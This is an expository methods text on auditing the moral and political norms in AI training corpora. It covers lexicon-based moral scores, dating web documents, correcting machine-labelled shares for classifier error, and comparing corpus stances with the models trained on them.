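| Level | Chance | Google Books | COHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or irrelevant | 50% | 84% | 78% |
| Virtue or vice | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Which of ten categories | 10% | 59% | 40% |

Averaged over all decades since 1800, the Google Books figures were similar (82%, 89% and 64%). The virtue scores of about 12,000 words also correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. For eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality, the scores roughly matched answers to a 2013 survey in 40 countries.

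The virtue-or-vice level seems fairly reliable, and the ten categories much less so. The relevance level may partly separate emotional words from bland ones, because its irrelevant seeds are all emotionally neutral. Xie and colleagues mention "dessert" as a word that is pleasant without being moral. Both checks against people's judgements use modern respondents, since readers from 1850 can't be surveyed. When Xie and colleagues searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest shifts, "propaganda" and "humiliation" moved towards vice, which is plausible, but so did "candour", "cheerfulness" and "exertion". An auditor should read passages from both ends of a curve before trusting it.

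### Why a trend can mislead

Words change meaning over time. "Gay" scores as morally irrelevant for most of the period, but it came to mean "homosexual" only in the 1930s, so the early part of its curve measures a different concept. The seed words also change meaning. Ramezani and colleagues found 396 words in the revised dictionary that moved strongly towards moral meanings between 1800 and the 1990s, and 290 that were stable. In the 1800s "discrimination" meant telling things apart, and in the 1900s the nearest neighbours of "worth" included currencies such as rubles and livres. Ramezani and colleagues point out that Wheeler and colleagues and Xie and colleagues assumed fixed meanings. An auditor can repeat the analysis with only the stable words to check whether the trend remains.

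The mix of books also changes over time. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) showed that scientific writing took up a growing share of Google Books during the 20th century. One sign is that the capitalized "Figure" used in captions became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. If moral words occur 50 times per 10,000 words in general books and 10 times in scientific ones, the overall rate falls from 46 to 34 when science grows from 10% of the text to 40%. Such a shift could explain part of the fall in general moral words, but not the rise in loyalty words, as Wheeler and colleagues note.

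Google Books also includes each book about once, however many people read it, so a prolific author can affect word frequencies more than a popular one. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about the character Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of World War II "Lanny" appeared more often than "Hitler" in the fiction collection.

One way to test whether a change in a corpus's composition explains a trend is to remove the suspected genre and count again. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues had found that phrases expressing distorted thinking had surged since the 1980s. *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributed the surge to an increase in fiction since 2000. In *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues replied that the phrases were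 43% more common in fiction, but that the growth of fiction would raise their frequency by only 16% from 1980 to 2019, much less than the observed rise. Subtracting the fiction counts hardly changed the curve. The same test works on a web corpus with labelled sources, provided the labels are right. Pechenick and colleagues found that the first version of Google's "fiction" collection contained many medical journals.

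COHA avoids the problem by keeping its genres balanced in every decade. *Diachronic semantic change in language* notes that it can therefore miss real changes in which genres the public prefers.

Scanning errors can also create false trends. Printers around 1800 used a long "s" that software reads as "f", so Google Books has "fame" for "same" and "faid" for "said". The same error would turn "sin" into "fin", and as printers dropped the long "s", "sin" would seem to become more common. Hart, Chiu and Epstein cite an error rate of about 2% for books published since 1900.

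Reprints make moral change look slower than it was because they add old opinions to the record of later years. Google Books dates each text by its year of publication and can include several editions, so a 1790 sermon reissued in 1880 counts as evidence about 1880. The distortion is greater for books that publishers kept in print because readers still admired them.

Even a real fall in the use of moral words need not mean a fall in moral concern. Writers may have moved to new terms, such as "inappropriate" for "wrong". They may also state a norm less often because it has become settled. Abolitionists had to write that slavery was evil, but a modern author rarely needs to.

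### The dispute over moral foundations

Sorting words into five foundations assumes that these are real divisions in moral thinking, and psychologists disagree about that. If the theory is right, answers to its questionnaire should fall into the same five groups everywhere. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* summarises studies in Brazil, New Zealand, Sweden and Turkey that found five groups, though sometimes with a poor fit, and a test across 27 countries that could not reproduce them. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the five groups did hold across 30 societies.

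A deeper objection is that morality has only one foundation. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that all moral judgement revolves around harm, which they define as an intentional agent causing damage to another mind. On this view, someone who condemns an "impure" act sees a victim whom others don't see. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) adds evidence that people's assumptions about who is vulnerable usually explain the link between their politics and their moral judgements better than moral foundations do. If that is right, an audit that reports "purity" and "care" separately may be treating one concern as two because people express it in different words. But the harm theory would be difficult to test by counting words, because a determined reader can find a victim in almost any condemnation.

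The theory's defenders have conceded some of this. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) accept that the original questionnaire performed poorly outside Western samples. They wrote a new one, using data from 25 populations, and split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards according to merit). They also found that the usual division between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups together may be mostly a Western pattern. They don't insist on a fixed number of foundations, and repeat an earlier remark that there may be 74 or five, "but certainly more than one". They object that a rival list of seven leaves out purity. Their respondents all had enough education to complete an online survey, so small traditional communities are still missing.

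An auditor can use the foundations to classify moral language without believing that they are universal. But the word lists leave out some moral concerns, such as honour, which Atari and colleagues name as a candidate foundation. A low count for every foundation could therefore mean that a text has little moral content or that its authors moralised in other terms. The fairness list needs the most care, because words for equality and words for merit can support opposite policies. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* found that purity words in conversations between parents and children mostly concerned physical dirt, and on the web they would also match soap advertisements.

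### Dating web documents

A web page has at least three dates: when someone wrote the text, when a site posted it and when a crawler copied it. The writing date usually matters most for an audit of norms, and it is the hardest to find. The crawl date gives the latest year the text could have been written. Web addresses often include a posting date, as in "/2014/05/", and a page's hidden metadata may have one too. Events mentioned in the text can show the earliest it could have been written, since a page that mentions the 1969 moon landing as a past event can't be older than the landing. Searching for the page's sentences in a library of dated books can show that the text is a reprint.

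For the remaining documents, an auditor can estimate the date from the language. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, trained a separate small model on text from each period, and found that these respected the divisions between periods better than an existing model fine-tuned on historical text. With such vintage models, an auditor can compute how probable a document is under each period d and combine that with the period's share of the corpus:

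p(d | text) ∝ p(d) × p(text | d)

Suppose 10% of the corpus dates from before 1900, and a document is 50 times as probable under the old model as under the modern one. The odds that it is old are (0.1/0.9) × 50, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. Such models tend to be overconfident on long documents, so the auditor should check the probabilities against documents with known dates.

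Parliamentary records are useful for measuring moral change because every speech has a date. *ChronoLens* (2026) used 45 million documents from five parliamentary traditions, covering 1803 to 2026, and found that languages differ markedly in when and how far they changed. A dating model for English therefore shouldn't be expected to work in other languages. Speeches are also only one genre. A historical novel or a modern sermon in the language of the King James Bible may look centuries old.

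Dating by language also risks circular reasoning. If the model treats "obey" as a sign of an old text, it will date modern defences of obedience to the 19th century, and support for obedience will appear to have died out. Masking the moral words before estimating the date reduces this problem, though other words on the same topic can still reveal the stance.

### Two periods behind one average

Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 passages that take a position on whether wives should obey their husbands, 400 written before 1900 and 600 after 1970. These numbers are invented. The last column shows the result if the dating method assigns 20% of each period's passages to the other period.

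| Period | Support | Oppose | Stance score | Score with dating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 340 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| After 1970 | 90 | 510 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Whole corpus | 430 | 570 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

In each period 85% of the passages agree with one another, although the overall score of −0.14 suggests a corpus whose authors were almost evenly divided. A corpus in which both periods scored −0.14 would have the same average but quite different contents. The difference could matter for a model, which can infer a prompt's period from its style.

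Weighting passages by how often they appear in training can change the score's sign. If developers repeat the older text three times, the model trains on 1,110 supporting passages and 690 opposing ones, and the score becomes 0.23.

Dating errors don't change the overall score, but they bring the scores for the two periods closer together, from 0.70 and −0.70 to 0.32 and −0.50. An auditor who finds a small difference between periods should check the dates before concluding that opinion hardly changed.

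## Labelling documents by machine and correcting for errors

Reading a document is a better way to tell a preacher from a villain than counting its words, but an auditor can't pay people to read 300,000 documents. Auditors therefore have people label a few hundred, then look for a program that mostly gives the same labels and run it on the whole sample. The program will make mistakes, so auditors also have to estimate how much they change the totals.

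### From codebook to total

A codebook is a written set of rules for assigning labels. For the norm that wives should obey their husbands, it might define three labels (supports, opposes, neither). It would also have to cover awkward cases, such as a historian who reports that others demanded obedience. The usual procedure then has four steps:

1. At least two people label the same few hundred documents separately, and the auditor measures how well they agree. If they have understood the codebook differently, the auditor revises it and they label a new batch.
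2. The auditor tries several classifiers or language models on some of the labelled documents and picks the one that agrees best with the people.
3. The chosen program labels the whole sample.
4. The auditor measures the program's error rates on labelled documents that played no part in choosing it, and uses them to correct the totals.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label sampled posts every day and estimate what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy. Experts review the model's instructions, and the team puts a measurement into use only if the model's labels come close enough to the majority vote of three people. Labelling this way is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth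 as much. The team keeps checking the labels after launch because the model, the posts and the policy can all change.

Human labellers should work without seeing the program's answer. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the language model's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards the verdict, so agreement measured this way will be too high.

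### Two pipelines for training text

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, studied how Common Crawl describes people of different nationalities, religions, ethnic groups and so on. They took sentences from more than three million English documents and searched them for 97 keywords, such as "Asian", "blind" and "Christian". Many matches did not refer to the relevant group, such as "blind" in "blind date" or "Christian" as a photographer's first name. For each keyword, they wrote a short definition, such as "a person who is autistic", and had the open language model Mixtral judge whether each of 1,000 sentences fitted it. They then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model that takes little compute to run on millions of sentences, to reproduce Mixtral's answers.

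A second classifier, built in the same way, labelled the regard for the person in each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of sentences labelled negative, at over 20%. Mixtral's instructions count a report of illegal activity as negative, so a news item about an assault by three white men gets the same label as an insult. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of these writers look down on white people. Writers may also mention that someone is white mainly when race is the subject, since people tend to leave out what they consider normal. An auditor of norms would need a codebook that separates a writer's contempt from a report of a crime.

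Regard labels do improve on plain co-occurrence. The words that appear disproportionately often with "Arab" are mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon". Udagawa and colleagues gave each word w a score for each group a and regard r:

score = min( p(w | a) / average over groups, p(r | w, a) / average over regards )

Because the score is the smaller of the two ratios, a word ranks high only if it is both unusually common near the group and unusually one-sided in regard. When the score is computed for negative regard, the top words for "Arab" include "terrorist" and "bomb". Across 53 nationalities, the 500 highest-scoring words included 47% of the negative stereotypes in an existing list, compared with 25% when words were ranked by co-occurrence alone.

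In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model directly on a much larger scale. Cohere's Command-A tagged 5.6 million items from pretraining, post-training and test datasets by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. The type closest to normative content covers shared moral, social and political attitudes. The labelling rules have to be very specific. Their codebook counts "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea" as cultural content because the answer depends on how people there address a superior, but excludes "Talk in Korean" because naming a language isn't enough.

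Command-A found cultural content in 65% of documents from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, but in only 12% of one dataset for instruction tuning, 18% of one for preference training and 0.8% of one for reasoning training. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the data contains less cultural content as training progresses. Some of the drop could come from the method, because Command-A labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a longer text has more chances to mention a festival or a local custom. The web sample also had 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so 65% isn't the share for CulturaX as a whole.

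The tags are unreliable. Sahu and colleagues checked them on 100 prompts written by volunteers, with three annotators per prompt. Agreement between annotators on the type of culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between Command-A and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. None of these prompts was a web page. Command-A did better in a second check on four published benchmarks, giving the expected tag for 68% to 100% of items, but the examples in its instructions came from those same four benchmarks.

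### Correcting the total

Let p be the true share of documents with some property and q the share that the program marks. The program's recall, r, is the share of true cases that it marks. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other documents that it marks by mistake. The marked documents are the true cases it caught plus its false alarms:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true share:

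p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for labels from language models. Suppose a program with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 marks 12% of documents as supporting wifely obedience. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 9.3%.

Errors in r and f carry over into the result. For large samples, the standard error is approximately

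SE(p) = √( SE(q)² + p²·SE(r)² + (1 − p)²·SE(f)² ) / (r − f)

If the 12% comes from 10,000 documents, recall from 100 labelled true cases, and the false-positive rate from 400 other labelled documents, the 95% interval runs from about 6.4% to 12.2%. Most of this width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so the interval would barely narrow if the program labelled a million documents. Dividing by r − f also makes every error much larger when the program marks true cases only slightly more often than other documents.

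For rare content, false positives distort the measured share far more than misses do. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation makes up 0.1% of views. A false-positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured share, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. If one document in 100,000 contains the claim that wives must obey, the same false-positive rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for each document correctly found. An auditor should therefore first narrow the search, for example to passages about marriage, and then run the program on those.

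Error rates can also differ between the groups an auditor wants to compare. Suppose 20% of passages endorse obedience in both sermons and forum posts, but the program's recall is 0.9 for sermons and 0.6 for forums, where people are more ironic. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both, it marks 22% of sermon passages and 16% of forum passages. Correcting both with the average recall of 0.75 gives 24% and 16%, although the true rate is 20% in each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse error in a real case. A language model graded two other models' answers to test questions, and correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. An audit therefore needs labelled documents from each source to estimate that source's error rates.

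### A corrected share below zero

Ceron and colleagues used the open language model Llama 3.1 to label documents by political leaning. One version of their study covers OLMo 2, whose pretraining mix it calls Dolma, and reports that Llama marked 4.2% of about 300,000 documents as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning. They had tested Llama on NewsLean, a set of 4,434 hand-labelled articles from popular American news sites. It correctly labelled 66% of the left-leaning articles, but also marked 14.1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning.

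With these rates, the corrected share for Dolma is

(0.042 − 0.141) / (0.66 − 0.141) = −0.19

or minus 19%, which is impossible. Using the error rates for all three categories at once doesn't help, since it gives −20% left-leaning, −8% right-leaning and 128% neutral.

The other published figures show that 14.1% is the share of neutral articles that the classifier marked as left-leaning, not the share of articles marked left-leaning that were really neutral. It is therefore a false-positive rate, and using the wrong number doesn't explain the negative corrected share. The test set has 1,148 left-leaning, 2,659 neutral and 627 right-leaning articles. If the classifier marked 66% of the left-leaning articles, 14.1% of the neutral ones and 5.6% of the right-leaning ones as left-leaning, it marked 758 + 375 + 35 = 1,168 in all. Of these, 65% were really left-leaning, which matches the precision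 that Ceron and colleagues report. If the right-leaning articles are also counted, the false-positive rate is 410/3,286, or 12.5%, and the corrected share is still about −16%.

Too few labels can also make a corrected share negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four shares corrected with it came out negative. Too few labels can't be the problem here, because the false-positive rate was estimated from 2,659 neutral articles and its 95% interval is about 12.8% to 15.4%.

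The remaining explanation is that the error rates measured on news don't hold for Dolma. A neutral news article is often about politics, and a classifier could easily read a balanced report on a climate bill as left-leaning. Most neutral documents in Dolma aren't political at all, and few classifiers would find a political slant in a recipe. The false-positive rate on Dolma is therefore probably much lower, but nobody has measured it. The result depends heavily on what it is, even if recall stays at 0.66:

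| False-positive rate on Dolma | Corrected left-leaning share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 0.3% |

Some studies set negative estimates to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the observed share is below the false-positive rate. For Dolma, setting the estimate to zero would imply that the corpus contains no left-leaning documents, although it includes many articles from the *Guardian* and *HuffPost*. A negative share is more useful as a warning that the error rates are wrong.

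The classifier's errors also make the balance between left and right less certain. On neutral news articles, it produced 2.6 false left-leaning labels for each false right-leaning one. In Dolma, it labelled 2.8 documents as left-leaning for each one it labelled as right-leaning. A completely neutral corpus could produce nearly the same ratio through false labels alone, if the errors are skewed the same way on web text as on news. However, the ratio in the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2 is about 12 to 1, far higher than the errors on news would produce.

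Ceron and colleagues have some independent evidence that Dolma leans left. They counted documents from news outlets whose leaning they knew, and gave less weight to left-leaning outlets because NewsLean contains more of them. Left-leaning outlets still accounted for 59% of the weighted total. This supports the direction of the imbalance, but the ratio is about 1.5 to 1, and such outlets supply only around 1% of the sampled documents.

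A better validation set would come from Dolma itself. A plain random sample would be inefficient, since 500 documents would include only about 21 that the classifier had marked left-leaning. As with keyword hits and non-hits, the auditor can instead have people read separate random samples of marked and unmarked documents. If a is the share of marked documents that readers call left-leaning, and b is the share of unmarked ones, then

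p = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose readers call 60% of 300 marked documents and 1% of 1,000 unmarked ones left-leaning. The estimated true share is then 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 4.1%. This estimate can't be negative, and it doesn't need error rates from news. The readers should also label non-political documents separately from politically balanced ones, because Ceron and colleagues' neutral category includes both.

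Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items from the same random sample as the measurement. Having more labels would not make up for drawing them from the wrong kind of text. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger set of labels would narrow the interval for its own correction, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the error rates carry over to the text being measured.

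### Do language models miss moral content?

If language models are good at recognising moral content, an auditor could use them to label a corpus by moral foundation. Two 2025 studies by the same two researchers reached conflicting conclusions about whether the models are good at this.

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) tested several language models on tweets and Reddit comments and found that they missed a great deal of moral content. It counted a text as expressing a moral foundation if *any* human annotator had said so. Smaller classifiers trained on such labels did better. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) instead used a Bayesian model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and combine the labels accordingly. Averaged over three datasets, the language models missed 19.4% of moral content and the human annotators missed 52.7%,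 but the language models had more false positives (16.1% against 10.1%).

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collection of Reddit comments:

| Foundation | Missed, any-annotator rule | Missed, Bayesian model | False positives, any-annotator rule | False positives, Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
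| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Purity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the definition of a correct answer. As an example, suppose 20% of comments appeal to authority, and each of three annotators recognises 45% of these and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Under the any-annotator rule, a comment that only one of them marks counts as an appeal to authority, and a language model that leaves it unmarked has missed one. In the Bayesian model, the probability that the comment appeals to authority is

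(0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55²) / (0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95²) = 0.43

so it probably doesn't. If two annotators mark it, the probability rises to 0.92.

The any-annotator rule also favours the trained classifiers, because they learned from labels made with that rule and the language models didn't. The classifiers still lose accuracy on text unlike their training data. One trained on tweets missed 17% of appeals to authority in other tweets, while one trained on Reddit comments missed 40% of them.

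The Bayesian study has a different weakness. It adds the language model to the pool as one more annotator, so the model's labels influence what counts as correct. In the example, suppose the language model has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.17. When one of the three people marks the comment, the probability rises from 0.43 to 0.79 if the language model also marks it and falls to 0.12 if it doesn't, so the more probable label matches the language model's in both cases.

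The researchers also had an independent expert review posts in which the language models had marked much more moral content than human annotators had. The expert agreed with the models' labels in most cases. In one post, a writer asks whether the French president should get rid of the Algerian "dictator". No annotator marked any moral content in it, while Claude labelled it with care, fairness and authority. The review shows that people miss some moral content, but it doesn't establish the overall error rate, because the researchers chose only posts on which the models and annotators disagreed in this direction.

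An auditor's choice of annotation standard can matter more than the choice of model. If Claude marks authority in 25% of comments, the error rates from *The Moral Gap* give a corrected share of 37%, and those from *Beyond Human Judgment* give 12%. The higher figure estimates the share of comments that at least one annotator would connect with authority, and the lower one estimates the share that a weighted consensus would. Auditors should state in the codebook which of these they are measuring. They should also keep the prompt fixed, because the error rates depend on it. When Skórski and Landowska encouraged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to label more freely, it missed 25% of appeals to authority on Reddit instead of 52%, but its false positives rose from 14% to 38%.

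### When the human labellers disagree

Low agreement between human labellers can mean that the codebook is vague, that some labellers are careless or that the texts are ambiguous. The auditor can fix only the first two problems. They can ask labellers to explain a sample of their disagreements, rewrite any rule that labellers understood differently and test the new version on fresh documents. If labellers still disagree, the auditor should keep each person's labels, because a majority vote would hide how much the result depends on who labelled the documents.

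Human errors also distort the program's measured error rates. Suppose 20% of documents contain a norm, and a reader misses half of them but makes no false alarms. The reader calls 90% of the documents norm-free, and one in nine of those contains the norm. Even a perfect classifier would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 11%, and an auditor who corrected for that rate would lower the estimated share from 20%, the true figure, to 10%.

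Disagreement can also affect the direction of a result. Ceron and colleagues had two master's students label 200 Dolma documents for support or opposition on eight policy issues. Their agreement was 0.81 on restricting migration but only 0.39 on liberal economic policy. On the economic issue, human labels in the test set put 44 documents in favour and 14 against, for a stance score of 0.52. The language model labelled 5% of the larger sample in favour and 13% against, for a score of −0.44. The 200 documents may not be a random sample of the larger set, so the scores don't have to match. But when the scores have opposite signs on the issue people found hardest to judge, the auditor should have people label more documents before reporting which side the corpus favours.

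### Judging a corpus with a model that learned from it

Language models learned from much the same web text that auditors want them to judge, so they may overlook norms they have absorbed from it. If the documents in a corpus presuppose that husbands make the decisions, a model trained on them may fail to flag "He lets his wife manage the accounts". This is most worrying for presupposed norms, because a model can recognise an explicit demand for obedience whether or not it has absorbed the norm.

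Udagawa and colleagues' work shows how such a bias could go unnoticed. They trained their regard classifier on labels from Mixtral, and it scored well on a test set checked by two Mixtral models. The score shows that the small classifier reproduces Mixtral's labels, but not that those labels match human judgements of regard. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's labels may be biased, and suggest collecting labels from a varied group of people or models. For a few groups, they did compare model labels with human labels at the earlier step, which decides whether a keyword refers to a person. Agreement between people and models was about as high as agreement among people, at 0.56 to 0.70.

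Human labels are the best available check on the program's errors. If people label a random sample of the corpus itself, the correction removes the program's average error, whatever caused it. A second language model is a weaker check because it probably learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes.

An auditor can also look for a shared assumption by reversing the roles in a sentence. If a program marks "She lets her husband manage the accounts" as a claim about who is in charge, but not "He lets his wife manage the accounts", it treats the husband's authority as normal. People can make the same assumption, so the labellers shouldn't all come from one background.

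## Comparing the corpus with the model trained on it

Once an auditor has corrected a corpus's totals, they can test whether those totals predict anything about the model. They need to measure the same quantity in the corpus and in the model's answers, such as a stance score. They also need many items to compare, because a match on one or two could easily be luck. They need a baseline too, such as a survey of the public or a corpus the model never saw, to show how good a match would be without any influence from the training text.

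The usual summary is Pearson's correlation. If cᵢ is the corpus's score on item i, mᵢ is the model's, and c̄ and m̄ are the averages,

r = Σ(cᵢ − c̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

The correlation ignores overall level and scale. A model that scores half as high as its corpus on every issue has a correlation of 1, and so does one that scores 0.3 higher on every issue. The correlation therefore doesn't measure whether the model is more extreme than its corpus, which researchers call "amplification".

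### Eight policy issues

One version of Ceron and colleagues' study compares three model families with their own training data: OLMo 2, Falcon 2 (trained on RefinedWeb), and Pythia (trained on the Pile).

To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Agreeing with free childcare for at least three days a week, for example, counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, and with 12 different instructions. The models answered every combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A statement's score s is the usual stance score, with agreements as support and disagreements as opposition. The score for an issue then gives more weight to firm answers:

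issue score = Σ |sⱼ| aⱼsⱼ / Σ |sⱼ|

Here aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1 on three statements in favour of welfare. The plain average is 0.53, but the weighted score is 0.80, which makes the model's answers look more strongly in favour of welfare than they were on average.

A language model judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. It read only documents that an earlier step had marked as left- or right-leaning. The table shows the results for Dolma, with stance scores calculated from the published, rounded shares.

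| Policy | Documents supporting | Documents opposing | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 12% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Expanded welfare state | 32% | 4% | 0.78 |
| Liberal society | 44% | 6% | 0.76 |
| Open foreign policy | 5% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Law and order | 11% | 16% | −0.19 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 3% | 7% | −0.40 |
| Liberal economic policy | 5% | 13% | −0.44 |
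| Restrictive financial policy | 2% | 7% | −0.56 |

The OLMo 2 base model's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with Dolma's and 0.91 with those of the mid-training mix. After post-training, the correlations with the post-training data were 0.92 or 0.93. The correlation between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb was 0.82. Between Pythia and the Pile it was 0.63, which was not statistically significant. The average correlation over all seven pairs was 0.87.

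Foreign policy was the one issue on which the base models and their corpora disagreed. The models supported an open foreign policy, while the pretraining documents leaned slightly against it. When the researchers read the material, they found that the same label covered different topics. The statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about the Middle East, Guantanamo, the war in Ukraine and American trade. An auditor who hadn't read the documents could easily have concluded that the models had departed from their training data.

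### How much a correlation of 0.87 shows

Eight issues are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The standard confidence interval for a correlation uses the transformation z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n items. For r = 0.87 and n = 8, z is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.45, and converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives a range of 0.43 to 0.98. For Pythia's correlation of 0.63, the range is −0.13 to 0.92.

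Averaging seven correlations doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all seven use the same eight issues and five involve versions of OLMo 2. Ceron and colleagues also take the small rise from 0.88 to 0.93 during training as a sign that the model's leanings were already in place after pretraining. They may be right, but eight issues are too few to distinguish between the two values.

A larger sample of issues wouldn't solve the next problem, which is that the corpora are nearly interchangeable. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.97 to 0.99. If corpora A and B correlate at r(AB), and a model correlates with A at r(AM), its correlation with B has to lie within

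r(AB) × r(AM) ± √((1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(AM)²))

Dolma and the Pile correlate at 0.99, and OLMo 2 correlates with Dolma at 0.88. OLMo 2's correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must therefore be between about 0.80 and 0.94, so comparing the model with the wrong corpus would have given a similarly strong result.

The match between the model and the corpus might not depend on the corpus. A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side of all eight issues with equal strength would score 1 on the four policies the left tends to favour and −1 on the other four. (Restrictive financial policy is hard to classify, since parties on either side may want it.) These scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the Dolma scores in the table, the same as OLMo 2's. Most of the correlation therefore comes from some policies having left-wing names and others right-wing ones. If the researchers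 had worded all eight so that a positive score meant left-leaning, this source of agreement would disappear, and the correlation would depend on whether the model leans furthest left where the documents do. That would be a much better test of whether the audit predicts anything in detail.

There is also a reason why the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one. The base models often contradicted themselves when the wording changed, and noise of this kind lowers correlations:

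measured r ≈ true r × √(reliability of corpus scores × reliability of model scores)

Reliability is the share of variation between items that isn't noise. If the true correlation were 0.95, and reliability were 0.9 for the corpus scores and 0.5 for the model's, the measured correlation would be about 0.64, close to Pythia's. So Pythia's low correlation doesn't show that its corpus failed to influence it. A base model has never learned to answer questionnaires, so its agreement or disagreement may have little to do with what it has learned about welfare.

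### Supreme Court cases and public opinion

Public opinion provides a more demanding baseline. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rights. A survey had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case, with three prompt formats and both answer orders.

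They then searched five corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for documents about each case, using two topic words and the names of the parties. The Dolma search returned between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the average rating was the corpus's score.

Dolma is the exact pretraining corpus of only two of the eight models, both post-trained versions of OLMo. The correlations between their answers and Dolma's scores were 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the 95% interval for the higher correlation is about 0.36 to 0.80. This is firmer evidence of a positive relationship than the eight policy issues provide, though the correlation is lower. A correlation of 0.63 means that Dolma's scores account for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers.

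To claim that a model is closer to its corpus than to the public, it isn't enough that one correlation is larger. Both use the same answers from the model, so their errors are related. Xu and colleagues therefore used Williams's test. Let a be the correlation between model and corpus, b between model and public, and c between corpus and public. Then

t = (a − b) √[ (n − 1)(1 + c) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(a + b)²(1 − c)³) ]

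where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. For 32 cases, t has to exceed about 2.05. Llama 3 70B correlated with RedPajama at 0.53 and with Democratic respondents at 0.48. If c is 0.3, an assumed value, t is only 0.28, and the researchers' own test also found no significant difference. Under the same assumption, a model that matches its corpus at 0.63 would have to match the public at less than about 0.27 to pass.

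Both OLMo models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the public, Democrats or Republicans. This is good evidence that the models don't simply reproduce average American opinion. It is weaker evidence that each model's views come from its own corpus, because GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma. Two older models were exceptions. T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and the multilingual BLOOMZ didn't correlate significantly with any of the corpora linked to it.

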